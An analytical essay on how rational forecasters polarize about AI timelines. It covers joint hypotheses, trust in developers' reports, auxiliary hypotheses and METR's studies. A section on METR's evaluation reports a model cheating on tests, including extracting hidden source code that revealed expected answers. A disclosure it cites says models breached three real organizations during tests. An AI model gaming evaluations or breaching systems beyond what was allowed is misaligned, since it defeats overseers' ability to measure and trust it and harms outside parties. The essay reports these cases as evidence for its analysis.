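Endless evidence eliminates some cases and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Everyone's probability therefore rises for each surviving case and falls to zero for each eliminated one. "Yes to both" is a single case, so Ann and Bob must move in the same direction on it.

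A single result can move two forecasters apart on two yes-or-no questions at once. Suppose the result is certain if both answers are no, has a 50% chance if both are yes, and can't occur if the answers differ. Ann starts with 80% on "both yes", 4% on "both no" and 8% on each mixed case. Bob starts with 4% on "both yes", 80% on "both no" and the same 8% on each mixed case. After the result, Ann's probability for "both yes" rises to 91%, while Bob's falls to about 2%. The divergence can't last, because the result is twice as probable if both answers are no as if both are yes, so further results of the same kind would eventually show which is true.

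No evidence can produce the pattern in the last row. "Yes to at least one" is the opposite of "neither", so Ann would have to raise "both" and lower "neither" while Bob did the reverse. A person's probability for a case rises only if the evidence is more probable in that case than they considered it overall. If Ann raises "both" and Bob lowers it, Bob must have considered the evidence more probable overall than Ann did. But if Ann lowers "neither" and Bob raises it, Ann must have considered the evidence more probable overall than Bob did, which is a contradiction.

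This matters to anyone whose decision depends on the answers to more than one question. An official might see a need to plan for mass unemployment by 2035 only if AGI arrives and gains carry over to real work. Suppose one forecaster gives each of these a probability of 5/8 and another gives each 3/8, and both then learn that the two answers are the same, either both yes or both no. Their probabilities that both answers are yes rise from 3/8 to 3/4 and from 1/8 to 1/4. Both now have more reason to plan for mass unemployment, though anyone who polled them on either question alone would see them polarize.

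### Populations that split into clusters

Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, simulates populations of agents who share a Bayesian network, its probability tables and all their evidence. The agents differ only in their priors for variables with no incoming arrows, and Freeborn spreads these priors evenly between 0 and 1.

In one simulation, 40 people have beliefs about whether the air pressure is low, whether a barometer is reliable and whether it reads "low". A reliable barometer is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is wrong 90% of the time. Everyone then receives the same 20 pieces of evidence that the reading is "low", each about 1.5 times as likely if the barometer reads "low" as if it doesn't. A "low" reading is likely if the pressure is low and the barometer is reliable, or if the pressure isn't low and the barometer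 is unreliable, so it is evidence that the two claims are either both true or both false. Someone who starts by giving both claims a 70% probability ends at about 82% on each, and someone who starts at 30% ends at about 18%. The population forms two clusters, one that believes both claims and one that doubts both.

Freeborn then adds two more variables, whether the barometer is aneroid and whether aneroid barometers are reliable. People who come to trust this barometer tend to accept both claims or neither, while those who distrust it tend to accept exactly one. The 60 simulated people split into four clusters. According to Freeborn's dissertation, *Polarization and Factionalization for Agents with Multiple, Related Beliefs*, such splits do not depend on specific starting conditions.

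Freeborn calls this "factionalization", meaning that beliefs on separate questions spread out and also become correlated. The paper claims that rational people who see the same evidence can only converge or factionalize, because their probabilities for whole combinations of answers must move closer together. This is too strong, because the proof concerns what people should expect on average, and Freeborn concedes in a footnote that surprising results could be exceptions. Ann and Bob's first benchmark jump, under their original table, is such an exception. It raises the total variation distance between their probabilities for the four combinations from 0.70 to 0.79 and Freeborn's own measure of distance by about a fifth.

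Clusters can also form when people mistrust evidence shared by those whose beliefs differ from their own. In Weatherall and O'Connor's *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), this mistrust causes people's opinions on unrelated questions to become correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that viewed AI as a controllable tool and one that viewed it as an uncontrollable agent. Either process could have produced these clusters, and a single survey cannot show which did.

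### A study of online persuasion

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used these models to interpret debates on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a badge to a reply that persuades them. The data covered 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. Partway through each discussion, a language model estimated the chance that the poster would award a badge. Language models also labeled the replies for ten strategies, and a regression related the strategies to the outcome.

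| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting attention | −0.48 |

A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more persuasion. The other five strategies, including appeals to credibility and emotion, had no statistically significant relationship with success. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that direct challenges engage the background beliefs on which people differ, whereas concessions first bring some of those beliefs into agreement, so that later evidence affects both sides similarly.

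The data are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because nobody measured the posters' background beliefs. Repliers may also concede more readily to posters who are already conceding points themselves, in which case the replier's concession did not cause the change of mind. Language models produced most of the labels, with limited human checking, and the models' forecasts of success scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast even after adjustment. The badge records one person being persuaded, so the study can't show whether anyone moved the other way.

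### Asking forecasters about combinations

Danenberg's limit on combinations suggests a more direct test. Researchers could ask forecasters for their probabilities of all four combinations before and after they see a shared result. Here is how Ann and Bob would answer before and after that first jump.

| Combination | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035, and gains carry over | 63% to 79% | 4% to 5% |
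| AGI by 2035, but gains don't carry over | 7% to 4% | 16% to 11% |
| No AGI by 2035, but gains carry over | 27% to 13% | 16% to 8% |
| Neither | 3.0% to 3.3% | 64% to 76% |

Ann and Bob have polarized on both questions, yet they moved in the same direction on every combination. A forecaster who treats all evidence as support for their own side would more likely raise their probability for the combination they favor and lower it for the opposite one. If Ann and Bob both did that, they would produce the pattern that Danenberg proves impossible for people who update correctly and agree on how probable the result was under each combination. That pattern would not prove bias, because they might disagree about a third question, such as whether the company tuned its model to the test, and so disagree about those probabilities.

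Some prominent forecasters agree on joint and conditional claims while disagreeing on the separate questions. In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together the teams behind two widely read, opposing forecasts. The AI 2027 team thought strong AGI, able to do virtually everything that top humans can, would more likely than not arrive within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagreed about how far benchmark scores overstate usefulness in real work. Yet they agreed that AI systems would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within a decade, would not be a normal technology. Some of them had spent two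 days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Rational polarization can leave this kind of agreement intact, but without earlier probabilities from both sides, we can't tell how their disagreement arose.

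## Different trust in AI developers' reports

In the examples so far, Ann and Bob agreed about what had happened and disagreed only about what it showed. AI forecasters often disagree about what happened too, because many results reach the public as a developer's own announcement. If Ann trusts the developer more than Bob does, the same announcement will change her beliefs more. This can widen the gap between them, but distrust alone doesn't make their beliefs move in opposite directions.

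### A report that may be hype

Suppose a developer announces a strong result. A reliable developer would do so with probability 0.8 if AGI is coming by 2035 and 0.3 if it isn't. An unreliable developer would do so with probability 0.7 either way. It doesn't have to lie every time, but its announcements don't depend on how close AGI is.

Let t be a forecaster's trust, meaning their credence that the developer is reliable. If the forecaster initially treats reliability and AGI as independent, then

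P(report | AGI) = 0.8t + 0.7(1 − t)

P(report | no AGI) = 0.3t + 0.7(1 − t)

This case uses the Bayesian network in which the hypothesis and a background variable both affect the data. Here the background variable is the developer's reliability. Ann and Bob start with their usual credences in AGI by 2035, and Ann trusts the developer far more than Bob does.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the developer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
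| Probability of the report if AGI is coming | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the report if it isn't | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.32 | 1.08 |
| Credence before and after the report | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.20 to 0.21 |

Both credences rise, but the gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 63. Ann's odds also go from about nine times Bob's before the report to about 20 times his after it, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the wider gap.

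As a forecaster's trust in developers falls towards zero, the likelihood ratio for the developers' reports falls towards 1 but never below it. Distrust of developers, like distrust of benchmarks, is therefore not in itself a reason to lengthen a timeline.

### What it takes to move in opposite directions

Now suppose an independent group tests the same system and finds it weak at real work. Ann and Bob both accept this finding and agree that its likelihood ratio is 0.6. Ann's credence drops from 0.84 to 0.76, and Bob's drops from 0.21 to 0.14. After both pieces of evidence, Ann's credence is above its starting value of 0.70 and Bob's is below his of 0.20, so they have polarized.

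Ann and Bob both treated the negative finding fairly. Bob became less confident because he gave the developer's report almost no weight, so it did little to offset that finding. With these numbers, anyone whose trust is above about 0.61 becomes more confident in AGI by 2035, and anyone whose trust is below that becomes less confident, whatever they believed beforehand. If Ann and Bob swapped their levels of trust, the same evidence would bring them closer together, to 0.60 and 0.26.

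This mechanism requires people to trust one source more than another before they see the evidence. It therefore explains the 1979 death-penalty experiment poorly, because the students had no prior reason to trust either of the two invented studies more. AI forecasters can have such reasons, because they have years of experience with the companies and the evaluators.

A single report can also polarize people if some of them think hype is a sign of trouble. Suppose an unreliable developer has a 0.6 probability of announcing a strong result if AGI is coming and a 0.9 probability if it isn't, perhaps because a company whose research has stalled needs good publicity to raise money. Ann's credence then rises to 0.83, while Bob's falls to 0.16. Bob's reasoning can be tested by checking whether developers made their boldest announcements when, as later became clear, their progress was slowing. Without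 evidence that they did, Bob should stay close to 0.20.

### How a report changes trust in its source

The report also gives Ann and Bob information about the developer. They update their trust by comparing how likely a reliable developer and an unreliable one were to make the report. For a forecaster with credence c in AGI by 2035, a reliable developer would have made it with probability 0.3 + 0.5c, and an unreliable one with probability 0.7. The forecaster's trust in the developer therefore rises only if c is above 0.8.

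Bob thinks a reliable developer would probably have had nothing impressive to announce, so his trust in the developer falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Ann's trust falls from 0.90 to 0.89 because she also finds the report slightly more typical of a developer that announces success whether or not it has succeeded. A third forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in AGI by 2035 would trust the developer more after the report.

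People's prior trust in AI developers affects how much the developers' reports change their credence in AGI, and their prior credence in AGI determines whether that trust goes up or down. We should expect people who doubt that AGI is near to grow less trusting over time of the companies that say it is. A survey that found this pattern would not show that the doubters were biased.

The effect of a report also depends on how surprising its claim is. Suppose a reliable developer would announce a spectacular result with probability 0.08 if AGI is coming and 0.03 if it isn't, while an unreliable one would announce it with probability 0.7 either way. For someone with complete trust, the likelihood ratio is still 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. But for Ann, whose trust is 0.9, the ratio is only 1.46, and her credence rises to 0.77 instead of 0.84. The less likely a reliable developer is to make a claim,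 the more weight she has to give to the possibility that it is hype.

In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) define incomplete trust by this sensitivity. Someone who trusts a source completely considers only the ratio between a signal's probabilities under different hypotheses, so making the signal ten times rarer under all of them doesn't affect how they update. Noor and Yang drop the requirement that only this ratio matters and keep the other properties of Bayesian updating that they identify. They prove that someone who updates this way still follows Bayes' rule, but applies it to a mixture of the process described to them and some other process, as Ann and Bob do. They give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam.

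### The charge of double-counting

Bob seems to have used the report twice. He trusted the developer less because of its content, and he also gave the report little weight because his trust was low. Lord and colleagues objected to much the same reasoning by the students in their study.

Bob can answer this by writing out the four combinations of AGI and reliability and updating each of them once.

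| | Bob's prior | Probability of the report | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, reliable developer | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| AGI, unreliable developer | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| No AGI, reliable developer | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| No AGI, unreliable developer | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The first two rows add up to his new credence in AGI, 0.21, and the first and third add up to his new trust, 0.06. Both come from the same update, in which he counted the report once, so he didn't use the lowered trust to calculate the new credence.

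He would double-count the report if he first lowered his trust to 0.06 and then used that figure, instead of 0.10, to decide how much the report shows about AGI. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake "pre-screening" and argue that it explains why people who disagree about a subject often disagree about the experts too, even if they began with the same beliefs and received the same information.

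In Bob's case the mistake would throw his estimate off by less than a percentage point. The error can be much larger when experts contradict each other. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% on AGI by 2035 and give each of two experts a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable expert is right 95% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. One expert says AGI will arrive by 2035 and the other says it won't. The two statements cancel out, so both forecasters should remain at 50%.

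If the forecasters pre-screen, the order matters. The one who hears the optimist first goes up to 72.5%. The pessimist then looks less credible, so this forecaster cuts trust in the pessimist to 37%, applies that reduced figure to the pessimist's statement and ends at 57%. The one who hears the pessimist first ends at 43%. They have polarized despite identical priors and evidence, purely because of this error. Hsiaw and Cheng find that differing first impressions of an expert's credibility can also lead to persistent disagreement.

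This error is hard to tell from correct updating, because distrust and disagreement go together in both. A forecaster who says "I was sceptical of this lab, and its latest claim makes me more so" could be doing either. One way to check would be to give people the same reports in different orders, since the order doesn't affect the final beliefs of people who update correctly on the complete set.

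### Judging sources by whether they agree with us

To update their trust correctly, forecasters also need a way to find out who is reliable. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor give a reason for using agreement as the test. People can't observe reliability directly, but if they trust their own judgment, others who have reached the same conclusions will seem reliable to them.

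O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated scientists who give less weight to results from colleagues whose credences are far from their own. Each scientist chooses between an established method that works half the time and a newer one that in fact works more often. They all see one another's results, and all the results are honest. In one example, two scientists have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that the newer method is better. The first tries it ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises the first's credence to 0.88 but the second's only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second will give even less weight to the first's next result.

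In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, when scientists ignored colleagues whose beliefs were far enough from their own, half of the simulations ended with one group convinced of the truth and at least one scientist permanently unpersuaded. No simulation without mistrust ended this way. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that the exact share depends on the settings they chose. The sceptics also never tried the newer method, so they produced no evidence of their own about it. Forecasters who think AI tools are useless and stop using them are in a similar position.

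O'Connor and Weatherall call the rule justifiable but don't claim it is rational. In their simulations nobody misled anyone, so the rule could only do harm. They contrast this with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954 and which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. Members of a community with such a source do better if they can learn to ignore it. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists might instead distrust sources whose evidence persistently differs from that of most others. This seems a better test for AI claims than agreement with one's own timeline, provided the other sources aren't repeating one another.

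People can also test a source against their own experience. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who never learn the truth directly, so they compare each source's reports with their own reasoning. These people know their reasoning is imprecise but are certain it isn't slanted. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy by correlation with the truth, and show that a tiny slant in people's reasoning can badly distort their trust in sources.

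To see why, suppose a programmer's impressions of AI progress have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfect source's reports would then have a correlation of about 0.1 with those impressions, and a worthless source's reports would normally have none. But a slight leaning that the programmer happens to share with a worthless source might produce a correlation of 0.05. The programmer knows that the highest possible correlation is 0.1, and so concludes that the source has an accuracy of 0.5.

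People in this model can come to trust a slanted source more than an accurate neutral one, and to overrate their own judgment. Reading a wider range of sources may not help and can make things worse. But disagreement is generally small when everyone follows a single unbiased source. The people in the model mistakenly rule out any slant in their own reasoning, but the results also hold for people who allow for a slant and assume it must be small. Using an AI system at work gives a forecaster some evidence about that system, but very weak evidence about what a company's unreleased models do in its laboratory. Gentzkow and colleagues find the greatest distortion when people's own evidence is very weak.

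### Whether a longer run of reports would settle it

If the developer in the original example kept making announcements forever, Ann and Bob would learn whether it was reliable. An unreliable developer would announce strong results 70% of the time, a rate no reliable developer would have. Once Ann and Bob noticed that rate, they would disregard all the announcements and return to credences of 0.70 and 0.20.

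In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), a more cunning source keeps people disagreeing about the truth even after endless messages. It wants people to act wrongly, so it sends the messages that an honest source would send if the truth were different. Suppose a reliable developer announces strong results 80% of the time if AGI is coming and 30% of the time if it isn't, and a deceptive developer does the reverse. If a developer turns out to announce strong results 80% of the time, either it is reliable and AGI is coming, or it is deceptive and AGI isn't coming. Ann ends up putting the probability that AGI is coming at 95%, and Bob puts it at 3%.

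The fall in Bob's probability depends on the assumption that a deceptive developer would hide its success if AGI were near, which is hard to believe of a company that needs investors. If a deceptive developer instead engaged in ordinary hype, claiming success 80% of the time whatever the truth, Ann would end at 96% and Bob at 22%, roughly where he started.

### What outsiders could check in three recent cases

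How much this affects AI forecasts depends on how much forecasters have to take on trust, which differs a good deal among three sets of claims from 2026.

Anthropic's figures about its own work are the hardest to check. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. If those models overrate work by other versions of Claude, the figure could be too high without anyone at Anthropic intending to mislead.

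METR's later assessment of Anthropic is the nearest thing to an outside check. It makes Anthropic's general account more credible but doesn't verify either percentage. An earlier outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), was less favorable. It gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two case studies are weak evidence, but a forecaster who gave Anthropic's figures no weight could reasonably lengthen their timeline a little after reading them, while one who trusted the figures ended up with a shorter timeline.

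Forecasters can accept GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with much less trust in its developer, OpenAI, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Humans solve every environment in the benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

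Someone who doesn't trust OpenAI at all can accept both numbers, so trust in OpenAI can't explain a disagreement about what Astra scored. A disagreement about which score is better evidence about AGI is about what the measurement means. But OpenAI's choice of words is evidence about how it reports results. The model with two kinds of developer leaves out a developer that reports truthfully but picks its best number. If a company always does this, forecasters should expect a strong headline figure whether or not progress is fast, and should give more weight to the full set of scores.

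OpenAI's mathematical results fall between these two cases. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

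Anyone with the files can rerun a Lean proof, so its validity doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript's title. Readers must wait for mathematicians to check the other manuscripts. Even if all the proofs were correct, forecasters would still rely on OpenAI for the facts that matter most to a timeline, such as how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, and how much help it had. Outsiders can't use the model, so they can't repeat the work.

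### How much trust developers deserve

People usually distrust developers' reports because developers have a financial motive to exaggerate. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company raising money benefits from a strong announcement whether or not AGI is near, so it has a reason to behave like the unreliable developer in the model. But this motive doesn't show that a company has exaggerated. A false claim about a released product is also risky, since customers and rivals can test it within days. That risk hardly applies to a claim about how much research Claude leads inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't easily test.

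A company's admission against its own interest is a reason to trust it more. Suppose a reliable developer would mention a serious weakness in its own evidence half the time, and an unreliable one only 10% of the time. If Bob's trust is 0.1 before he reads such an admission, it rises to 0.36. OpenAI's warning about errors and Anthropic's note about its ratings are also such admissions, but they are probably weaker evidence of reliability than the one in the example, because a brief caveat does a company little harm and may make its main claim more persuasive.

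Disclosures of danger are harder to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The disclosure could drive away customers and attract regulators, so it is good evidence that Anthropic reports its safety failures. But it also gives investors evidence that the models are powerful. A forecaster who wants to know whether a company exaggerates its progress would learn more from an admission that a model had fallen short of the company's own predictions.

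A single level of trust for each company is therefore too crude. Ann and Bob can both accept a Lean proof and the ARC Prize Foundation's scores while disagreeing about the 26%. Polarization through trust is most likely over claims about research inside the companies, and short-timeline forecasts depend heavily on those claims. METR has access to internal data, so Bob can rely on METR instead of Anthropic. But because of Anthropic's redactions, he has to take METR's word for much of what that data showed.

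## Auxiliary hypotheses that protect a forecast from any result

Even if Ann and Bob both trust METR completely, its findings bear on AGI only through further assumptions, such as that a test suited the model or that the people in a trial used their AI tools well. When a result goes against a forecast, the forecaster can drop one of these auxiliary hypotheses and keep the forecast. Sometimes that is right. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes how the astronomer Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity in this way. Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted, so in 1845 he gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and he died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general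 relativity explains Mercury's orbit without it.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary A together imply that an event E won't happen, and then it does. It follows only that H and A aren't both true. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis of physics alone, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but not which one. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to everything we believe. The question of how to distribute the blame is called the Duhem–Quine problem. Imre Lakatos thought that scientists protect the "hard core" of a theory by giving up auxiliaries in the "protective belt" around it.

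The standard Bayesian answer is to give each combination of hypotheses a probability and update them all. Jon Dorling proposed it in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach developed it. Let H be "AI will be able to do AI research unaided by 2030", let A be "skills that AI shows on tests soon show up in ordinary work", and let E be a trial in which experienced programmers get no faster with AI. If H and A are both true, E cannot happen. Otherwise, E has a probability of 0.5. A forecaster starts with a probability of 0.8 for H and 0.5 for A, and treats them as independent.

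| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| H without A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A without H | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The forecaster's credence in H falls from 0.8 to 0.67, while the credence in the auxiliary, A, falls much further, from 0.5 to 0.17. For a sceptic who starts with 0.2 on H and the same 0.5 on A, credence in H falls to 0.11, but credence in A falls only to 0.44. The two now disagree about A, although they didn't before. But both have become less confident in H, and each one's odds on H have halved.

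A second trial with the same result wouldn't change anyone's mind, because the three surviving combinations all assign that result the same probability. Someone who has already given up an auxiliary and adjusted their confidence for it can therefore reasonably keep their view when the disappointing result is repeated.

Howson and Urbach applied this method to William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83. Howson and Urbach started with probabilities of 0.9 for Prout's claim and 0.6 for the accuracy of the measurements, and calculated that the chlorine result lowered these to 0.88 and 0.07. That would explain why Prout's followers blamed the measurements, which were in fact roughly right. The false auxiliary hypothesis was that all chlorine atoms weigh the same. Nobody had thought to question it, and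 Bayes' rule can shift probability only among the possibilities that someone has listed.

### Objections to the Bayesian answer

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has none. In his own version, the evidence affects H only by ruling out the combination of H and A. The new credence in H is then

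P(H | E) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

With the figures above, this is 0.8 × 0.5/0.6, or 0.67. The fraction is never above 1, so the probability of H can never rise, and it falls further the more probable A was. If the forecaster had given A a credence of 0.9, the probability of H would have fallen to 0.29.

Fitelson and Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is far stronger than it looks. The worked example satisfies it only because the surviving combinations all make E equally probable. Suppose instead that the forecaster blames something unspecified about the trial, and that E has a probability of just 0.1 when H is true and A is false. The probability of H then falls to 0.29 instead of 0.67. A vague excuse therefore protects a forecast much less than a specific one that would have led us to expect the result.

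A failed prediction can also raise a forecaster's credence in H. Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and A is false, and 0.3 if H is false. The forecaster's credence in H rises from 0.8 to 0.86, while that of someone who had given A a credence of 0.9 would fall from 0.8 to 0.55. Different credences in A can therefore move two people's credences in H in opposite directions, but only if whatever replaces A makes E more probable than the rival view does. The hypothesis of an unseen planet met this condition for the orbit of Uranus. For the programming trial, a forecaster would have to argue, with evidence, that AI tools slow people down at first because they are powerful enough to change how people work.

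Philosophers haven't settled which treatment is best. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Dorling's model with Strevens's and favors Dorling's. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the whole Bayesian approach fails to show which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists often solve this problem by testing the auxiliaries separately. Bayesians can use such tests to get better credences in A, but their calculation can't replace the tests.

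Gershman uses Strevens's model to explain why people's beliefs survive so much contrary evidence. He argues that this can be rational if people start out confident in the main hypothesis and consider only a few auxiliaries, each of which makes the contrary evidence nearly certain. He cites signs that everyday thinking works like this. For example, when four-year-olds see a cause produce its effect only some of the time, they infer a hidden obstacle rather than chance.

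He grants that motivated reasoning could also explain many of his examples, and he doesn't claim that people are perfectly rational. One experiment he describes found both rational inference and bias. Dorfman and colleagues asked people to choose between two mines to find gold. They told some participants that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Participants learned more from finding rocks when there was a tycoon, as they should have, because the rocks then had to be genuine. They also gave too much weight to good news overall.

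### What each camp can blame

Short-timeline forecasters have to explain why AI sometimes achieves less than they would expect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, offered two explanations. The first was that companies would take so long to fit AI into their work that its economic effects would lag behind its abilities and then arrive abruptly. The second was that simple obstacles "hobble" models, so that users get less out of them than they could, which evaluators call poor elicitation. A third explanation is saturation, which means that a test can't measure further progress once models solve nearly all of it. Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph is an example.

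Long-timeline forecasters have to explain why AI does so well on tests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspected in 2023 that a model had seen the test questions in training (contamination). They cited a programmer's finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy competition problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Andrej Karpathy, who has put AGI about a decade away, blames training aimed at the tests. He wrote in 2025 that developers can train on anything a computer can score automatically. Marcus and Naam stress that performance is unreliable, which is why Naam prefers time horizons that require success 80% of the time.

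All six explanations are sometimes true, and more than one can apply to the same model. A model can have learned the answers to one test, while another test fails to elicit its full ability. The problem is when forecasters choose an explanation based on which result they need to explain. Two of METR's studies make this easy to do.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a forbidden strategy as cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon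 estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 puts it about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A long-timeline forecaster can use the lowest figure and argue that a model that breaks the rules can't be relied on to do the job, while a short-timeline forecaster can use the highest and argue that a model clever enough to find the hidden answer could have done the task honestly if asked properly. Each argument needs an auxiliary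 hypothesis about what cheating shows, and the test results support neither hypothesis.

One advantage of METR's rule of counting cheats as failures is that METR adopted it before seeing these results. But the rule measures how often the model succeeded without cheating, while an AGI forecaster wants to know what the model could do. Discarding the cheats seems fairer, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

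METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, which gives the short-timeline explanation some support. The explanation can also be tested, because if the cheating hid real ability, the same model should solve many of the same tasks after METR closes the loopholes and clarifies the instructions. If the model fails them, the lower figure was more accurate.

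METR considers none of the three time horizons a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Someone who expects a sudden jump can object that the trend is what is in dispute. The other scores are harder to dismiss for anyone who trusts OpenAI's figures. The three time horizons should hardly change either camp's view, since each camp can explain whichever one it dislikes with an untested assumption.

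### A slowdown and its flawed follow-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier METR trial that had a much clearer result. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

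Anyone who expected a speed-up could blame many different auxiliary hypotheses for the result. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, and five of them would matter most to a dispute over timelines.

| Explanation | Camp it suits | What the evidence suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The models were out of date | Short timelines | Unlikely: most programmers used leading models of the time |
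| The programmers were using AI badly | Short timelines | Unclear: no visible learning over 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
| Poor elicitation | Short timelines | Unclear: they drew little output from the models, but so did studies that found speed-ups |
| The programmers knew their code unusually well | Short timelines | Likely: AI slowed them more on familiar tasks |
| AI output was unreliable | Long timelines | Likely: they accepted under 44% of it |

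Each camp therefore had evidence for its explanation. The trial took place where human experts have the greatest advantage, which limits what it shows about other work. It also showed a real weakness in the AI systems. Becker and colleagues warn that the evidence on individual explanations is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test so many separately.

They also found that AI agents could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation and important tests. Such work might pass an automatic check, but a project's maintainers would not accept it. In his talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker argues that differences in what each measurement counts as success can explain both the benchmark gains and the slowdown. This explanation is better than distrusting one of the results, because anyone can check what the agents left out.

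In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time needed by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the original programmers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both are consistent with no effect.

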